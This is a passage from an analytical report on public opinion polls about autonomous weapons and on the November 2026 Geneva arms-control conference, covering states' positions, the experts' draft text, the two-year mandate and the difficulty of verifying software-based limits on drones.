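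In *Morally opposed?* (2026), Horowitz and Sarah Maxey distinguish between people who object on moral principle to removing humans from life-and-death decisions and people whose opposition depends on the expected results. Their experiment suggests that the second group is larger, at least in the United States. Rosendorf and colleagues recommend that campaigners combine warnings about accidents with moral arguments, because the warnings may win support quickly but could lose it if the technology improves.

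### How wording changes the answer

The best-known polls come from Ipsos, which asked about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019) reports that in December 2018, 61% of adults opposed the use of these weapons, 22% supported it and 17% were unsure. Opposition was highest in Turkey (78%), while half of respondents in India were in favour. A similar poll in January 2017 found 56% opposed, but it covered fewer countries, so part of the rise may reflect the change in countries surveyed.

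The most recent comparable figure is also 61%, from a survey of 28 countries in the winter of 2020–21, according to Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021). Ipsos also polled 27 countries in autumn 2024, but its announcement, *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024), describes the method without giving results.

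A more recent American poll shows how much people's answers depend on the question. In March 2026, the polling company Morning Consult asked the same 2,200 adults two questions for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (*National Tracking Poll*, 2026). The first was whether they agreed that decisions about lethal force should "involve meaningful human judgment, not be left entirely to artificial intelligence systems". The second was whether AI weapons should "ever be allowed" to choose for themselves "when to take a human life", with no person making the final decision.

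| | Human judgment in decisions about lethal force | AI weapons ever deciding on their own |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 75% | 29% |
| Disagree | 11% | 57% |
| Not sure | 14% | 14% |

Of the people surveyed, 75% agreed with a statement favouring human control and 11% disagreed. For a statement that would give the machine more freedom, 29% agreed and 57% disagreed. The two agreement figures add up to 104%, so at least 4% of people must have agreed with both statements.

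People can agree with both statements without contradicting themselves. They may want human judgment as a rule but accept an exception for missile defence, and the word "ever" prompts people to think of exceptions. But the first statement is easy to agree with, because "meaningful human judgment" sounds good and few people want to leave anything "entirely" to a machine. People who tend to agree with any statement increase the majority for human control in the first question and reduce it in the second. The group's press release, *Three quarters of Americans support limits on AI surveillance, autonomous weapons* (2026), used the larger figure in its headline.

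The contrast is even bigger in the nine-country survey. Respondents rated, from 1 to 7, their agreement that machines should "never" make decisions about life and death without human control, and the nine national means average 6.0. Yet the defence system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention" averaged 4.5. If everyone had taken "never" literally, the system's rating would have been close to 1. The description probably raised its rating, since it mentioned defence, enemy units and a battlefield, but no civilians. Jungherr and colleagues expect that moral objections would have mattered more if the survey had described an attacking weapon.

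Giving respondents a list of possible answers also changes the result, because it is much easier to tick a reason than to think of one. Amnesty International USA reports that 54% of opponents in the 2018 poll said such weapons would be "unaccountable". In the experiment, only about 4% raised responsibility unprompted, though the participants and questions also differed.

### Does opinion restrain governments?

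Campaigners think public opinion should influence policy on autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Global poll shows 61% oppose Killer Robots* presents the 2018 result as support for a treaty, and Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) argues that public concern is a reason for political leaders to act. Some also argue that weapons the public finds abhorrent are forbidden by the Martens Clause, a passage in the 1977 additions to the Geneva Conventions that appeals to the "dictates of public conscience". Others interpret the clause differently, but Rosendorf and colleagues note that concern for public conscience has helped to drive negotiations on other weapons.

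Governments have often gone against the majorities in these polls. Most people in Russia, South Korea and the United States opposed the weapons in 2018, while all three governments refused to negotiate a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Europe poll supports killer robots ban* (2019) reports that 73% of people in ten European countries wanted their country to work towards a ban, though none of the ten governments was pursuing a new law at the time. The British public was the most sceptical in the 2026 survey, but within months British officials were considering whether to stop requiring humans to choose targets, according to Semafor.

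The dispute over Claude is another example. On 26 February 2026 the technology policy think tank ITIF published *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a Morning Consult poll of 1,976 American adults. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to give up two such limits.

These cases show that a majority in a poll cannot compel a government, but public opinion may still have influence, because the same governments might have gone further if the public had been enthusiastic. Jungherr (2026), in *International Public Opinion on Government Use of Data-Driven Capabilities*, suggests that public scepticism about technology could matter because governments face less demand for policies that favour the technology, and because officials may share their society's scepticism. Both effects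 are hard to detect, and the nine-country survey did not measure how policymakers respond.

Public opinion may affect what officials say more than what they do. When Admiral Cooper described the use of AI against Iran, he stressed that humans would always make the final decision to shoot. Officials would have less reason to say this if they thought the public didn't care. But they can keep this promise without changing much if the person approving a strike hardly checks it.

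Governments can also influence opinion, particularly by pointing to a rival. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but support rose if another country was developing them (Axios, *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, 2025). Horowitz's 2016 study suggests that a promise to protect troops would also increase support. Governments that want such weapons can usually make both arguments, and the public can rarely check whether they are true.

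Public opinion is therefore probably a real but narrow constraint, strongest for weapons that kill with no human involved, as Jungherr and colleagues conclude. Many people have yet to form a view, so the constraint could grow after a well-documented disaster involving an autonomous weapon. A disaster blamed on a human pilot might instead make them more accepting of autonomous weapons.

### Disapproval and distrust

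Opposition in a poll doesn't necessarily mean distrust, because a person can be sure a weapon will work and still think it wrong to use. In the 2018 Ipsos poll, 66% of opponents said such weapons would cross a moral line, and in the 2020–21 poll, 42% of opponents worried about technical failures. People could give more than one reason, so many probably hold both views.

The experiment separates distrust of the weapons' accuracy from the belief that a human should decide better than the polls do. Participants who switched to the autonomous drone after reading that it was safer had mostly distrusted its accuracy. About a third still chose the piloted drone after reading that it was much more likely to hit civilians. Some of them may not have believed the figures, which would also be distrust, but others presumably thought that a human should decide even if that meant more mistakes. Better test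 results might persuade opponents who distrust the weapons' accuracy, but would be irrelevant to those who want a human to decide regardless.

People can support AI weapons without trusting them. Those who want the weapons only because a rival is building them may have little confidence in them but be more afraid of the rival. Such people may account for some of the positive link between perceived risk and support in the nine-country survey.

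Balis and O'Neill count society's permission as a form of trust because it concerns the purpose for which an army uses AI. The polls measure something close to this permission, but they are much weaker evidence of whether people would depend on a particular weapon. Lushenko's ratings from officers were similarly limited because they mixed accuracy with approval.

Most respondents would not have to depend on the weapon as people near its targets do. Rosendorf and colleagues asked Americans about an attack on a Nigerian village, and Jungherr and colleagues did not survey Ukraine or any other active war zone. A resident of Zaporizhzhia might care more about whether the drone avoids hitting the apartment building than about who chose the target, or might find the machine's choice even harder to accept, but these surveys do not show which.

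## The Geneva conference of November 2026

Only an agreement between governments could limit the weapons of both sides in a war, since British or American public opinion has no effect on Russian drones. Diplomats have been discussing such an agreement in Geneva since 2014, and many of them hoped that a conference there in November 2026 would start negotiations on a treaty. The conference ended on 21 November with a decision to spend two more years writing a document that may never become binding.

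### The convention and its expert group

The diplomats meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The treaty covers weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The detailed rules are in separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that join it.

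Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can stop a proposal. According to the Guardian, whose report Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarises, they have passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. (They did agree on a protocol about unexploded munitions in 2003, but it mainly deals with clearing them up after a war.)

In 2023 the members told their expert group on autonomous weapons to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", and to do so "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The last phrase leaves open whether the result will be legally binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its text on the night of 4 September 2026.

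### What the experts' text would restrict and prohibit

The text covers weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without a human operator's intervention. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained on its last day, according to a United Nations transcript, that the definition depends only on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. The definition excludes attacks in which people choose the specific target and the timing. As in American Directive 3000.09, the exclusion also applies if they choose a specific group of targets, but not if they choose a whole category, so the Zaporizhzhia drone would be just as hard to classify.

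The fullest public account of the conference documents is 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a report by a Japanese news site. By its account, the experts' text calls on states to:

- keep autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command;
- set suitable limits on the scale, duration and area of an operation and on the types of target;
- make it possible, where feasible, to stop or disable the weapon;
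- guard against bias in data and AI models, and against automation bias.

It adds that nobody can transfer responsibility for using a weapon to a machine.

These restrictions apply to autonomous weapons in general. Many states also wanted a second tier of outright bans, and they disagree about whether they got one. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a meeting the following week, France praises the text's "clear prohibitions" and Brazil complains that others had diluted them. Brazil particularly regretted the lack of a ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit. The Red Cross found that the experts had confirmed general principles of the law of war but could not agree on specific bans, which suggests how both countries could be right. The text therefore contains prohibitions, but they add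 little or nothing to what the law already forbids.

Brazil also said that the final version had lost its references to reliability, predictability and traceability. Reliability and predictability would do much to make a weapon trustworthy, and traceability would help investigators find out why it failed. Austria blamed a few delegations that had demanded last-minute changes, but did not name them.

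### The states that wanted a treaty

On 13 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a new protocol within a year. They argued that states should settle their remaining disagreements in negotiations instead of discussing them all again.

The size of their support depends on what states are asked to support. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, including 66 of the convention's members, just over half. Khaama Press, drawing on Reuters, reported that around 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the convention's members to start negotiating. But the resolution called for negotiations on "an instrument", so a government could vote for it without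 wanting a binding one.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) still wants the two bans it recommended in 2021, on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. In a working paper for the September session, it proposed limiting the targets of all other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature" (ICRC, 2026). These include battle tanks but not objects such as propane tanks, which become military objectives only when an army uses them. Armies could no longer use autonomous weapons against some lawful targets, but the software would not have to determine how an object is being used.

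In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups call for a one-year deadline to act before the weapons become "entrenched in military practice". Their concern about timing is reasonable, because an army that has bought thousands of drones and trained its crews has more to lose from a ban than one that is still testing them. The groups also accuse some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule.

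### The states that opposed one

The United States argued in a paper of 4 November that a non-binding text would be best because states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians if armies used them properly.

The argument about speed is fair, since the experts needed three years just to agree on elements. But a government can also abandon a non-binding text quickly, and is most likely to do so in a war, when the limits become inconvenient.

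Russia went further, telling the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for any additional restrictions or prohibitions. It accepts that people must control these weapons but wants each state to decide how, which would do little to reassure an opponent. It also wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion, whereas the United States was willing to work on a text.

Israel also opposed the treaty proposal and was one of the five states that voted against the October resolution, along with the United States, Russia, Belarus and North Korea. Khaama Press does not give Israel's reasons, which may differ from the American and Russian ones.

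Some states that did not reject a treaty outright still had doubts. India wanted more time and warned against stigmatising new technology. Singapore said that binding rules would have little effect if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, which its supporters negotiated outside the convention, gives some support to both sides. Many countries destroyed their stocks even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving because they feared Russia.

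### Five days and a night

Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference. According to Al Bayan's *الأمم المتحدة تفشل في التوصل إلى حظر ملزم لـ "الروبوتات القاتلة"*, Russia blocked all formal discussion at the start by refusing to approve the agenda. It also demanded sharp limits on the speaking rights of the European Union and other observers, but the conference rejected the demand. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings.

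At the conference, the members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and never formally reviewed how the convention was working, which is the usual purpose of a review conference. Procedure had also caused trouble in 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes an annual meeting that year that lasted 31 minutes because the delegations skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report.

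The talks ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that campaigners blamed Russia most, but also the United States. The final document does not record who objected or why. Because Russia was blocking a treaty mandate, it is unclear whether the United States would have blocked one on its own.

### What the members agreed

The expert group must now "elaborate by consensus" an instrument, again without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it will be. The Japanese report compares this decision with the proposals before it. The values in the last column are calculated by multiplication.

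| | Result | Deadline | Meetings | Days before the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American proposal | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year | 30 |
| Seven-country proposal | A draft protocol | 2027 | 25 days in 2027 | 25 |
| Another proposal at the conference | A draft protocol | 2028 | 15 days a year | 30 |
| Decision | An instrument of undecided nature | 2028 | 10 days a year | 20 |

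The members combined a deadline from the treaty camp with the number of meeting days a year that the United States had proposed. This left 20 days of meetings, fewer than any of the proposals would have allowed. Much of the bargaining takes place between sessions, but 20 days is very little for a text on which the experts have already spent 30.

The decision goes further than the last mandate, because the group has to write the instrument itself instead of a list of elements. Russia had to accept at least that much. But the group must also recommend, again by consensus, whether the members should adopt the result as a binding protocol, so the same governments can object again in 2028.

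Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement". According to Anews, she told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are accurate, but any of 128 governments can block a binding instrument, so the prospect of one is a weak basis for planning.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, as they did over mines. The General Assembly decides by majority, and the October vote suggests they would have one. Russia has called other forums counterproductive, and South Africa, which wants negotiations, also warned against moving the talks. A treaty made elsewhere could contain real bans, but the states that matter most would probably stay out. Threatening to move the talks may be more useful than moving them, since the threat gives Russia and the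 United States a reason to offer something in Geneva.

### Why a promise about software is hard to believe

Past arms control agreements between enemies mostly limited weapons that could be counted. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, and an inspector can look inside. Autonomy depends largely on software, and an update can make a piloted drone autonomous without changing how it looks, so an inspector's findings could be out of date within hours.

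The experts' definition does not solve this problem. If "capable" means capable with the software now installed, a state could keep thousands of piloted drones outside the rules and convert them on the day a war began. If it means capable after an update, the rules would cover almost any drone with a camera and a decent computer. France and the United States said that the experts had not settled how states should review a modified weapon, so the new group will have to return to the question.

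Each government also fears that it will be slower than a rival that cheats and whose drones do not wait for a pilot. Suppose a government values restraint by both sides at 1 and an unrestricted race at 0, and puts the harm of being the only one to hold back at 4. Suppose also that it would gain nothing by cheating. If p is the chance that its rival keeps the agreement, restraint is worthwhile when

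p − 4(1 − p) > 0, which gives p > 0.8

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a government can sincerely want limits and still refuse them because it is only 70% sure its rival will comply. If it would gain more from cheating than from mutual restraint, it has reason to cheat even when it is certain its rival will comply, and only the risk of detection might stop it.

Some weapons bans have lasted without inspections. The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspections, and it had 111 members by May 2026. States adopted it in 1995, before anyone had used such weapons in war. Blinding lasers give an army little advantage in battle, so a state that gives them up loses little even if its enemy cheats. A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons might also last without inspections, because commanders have little use for a weapon whose behaviour they cannot foresee. A ban on autonomous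 weapons that target people would be harder to sustain, since an army under attack by infantry could find them very useful.

### Testing a software fingerprint

In September the United States proposed that governments voluntarily tell each other how they apply the law of war to autonomous weapons, partly to build confidence. India suggested something similar. These exchanges would take little effort and could start at the group's next session. They would prove little about any particular weapon, because each government would choose what to reveal, but they would be more convincing if governments gave specific figures, even embarrassing ones. The Pentagon, for example, could report how many weapons have gone through the senior review that its directive requires.

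Inspecting the code would reveal much more, but Turkey has already stated that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data. There are military as well as commercial reasons for secrecy, because an enemy who knows how a drone recognises a tank can work out how to disguise one.

A software fingerprint might overcome that objection. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a standard mathematical function produces from a file of any size. Changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the string. A state could give inspectors the fingerprint of its approved drone software, and they could later compare it with the fingerprint of the software on drones they picked at random.

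The sampling is easy. Suppose a state declares 10,000 drones and secretly alters 1,000 of them. Each random check has a 90% chance of finding an unaltered drone, so inspectors who make 29 checks have about a 5% chance of missing the fraud (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05). If the state alters only 100 drones, inspectors need about 300 checks for the same chance, which a small team could manage.

Cheating is easy. A state that expects an inspection can restore the approved software beforehand and remove it afterwards. It can also hide a stock of undeclared drones. An altered drone might report the approved software's fingerprint, so inspectors would have to read its memory with their own equipment.

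Checking honest states' drones would also be difficult. An army that updates its software every three weeks produces about 17 new fingerprints a year for each type of drone, and inspectors cannot tell from a fingerprint whether an update added a better map or a new targeting mode. A match shows only that the software has not changed. To learn what the software does, inspectors would have to test it, perhaps by flying the drone over decoys with its radio link cut and seeing whether it attacked one. They could still miss a mode that requires a secret code.

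Fingerprints therefore suit large weapons that change slowly and are hard to hide, such as a warship's missile defence. They are much less useful for cheap drones, where the temptation to cheat is probably greater.

For drones, investigators may learn more from attacks that have already happened. The Ukrainians who examined the computer module from Zaporizhzhia say they could read its list of targets, which Russia would have been very unlikely to share in an exchange of good practice. Armies can prevent investigators from reading such lists by encrypting their software. A treaty could require each launch crew to record its orders and the drone's software version, and require the state to produce that record after a disputed attack. If the state deposited a digital fingerprint of the record when it was made, others could detect later changes, but the record could still have been false from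 the start. Such a rule would need the language on traceability that the experts dropped in September. Its supporters can try to restore that language when the group meets on 1 March 2027.
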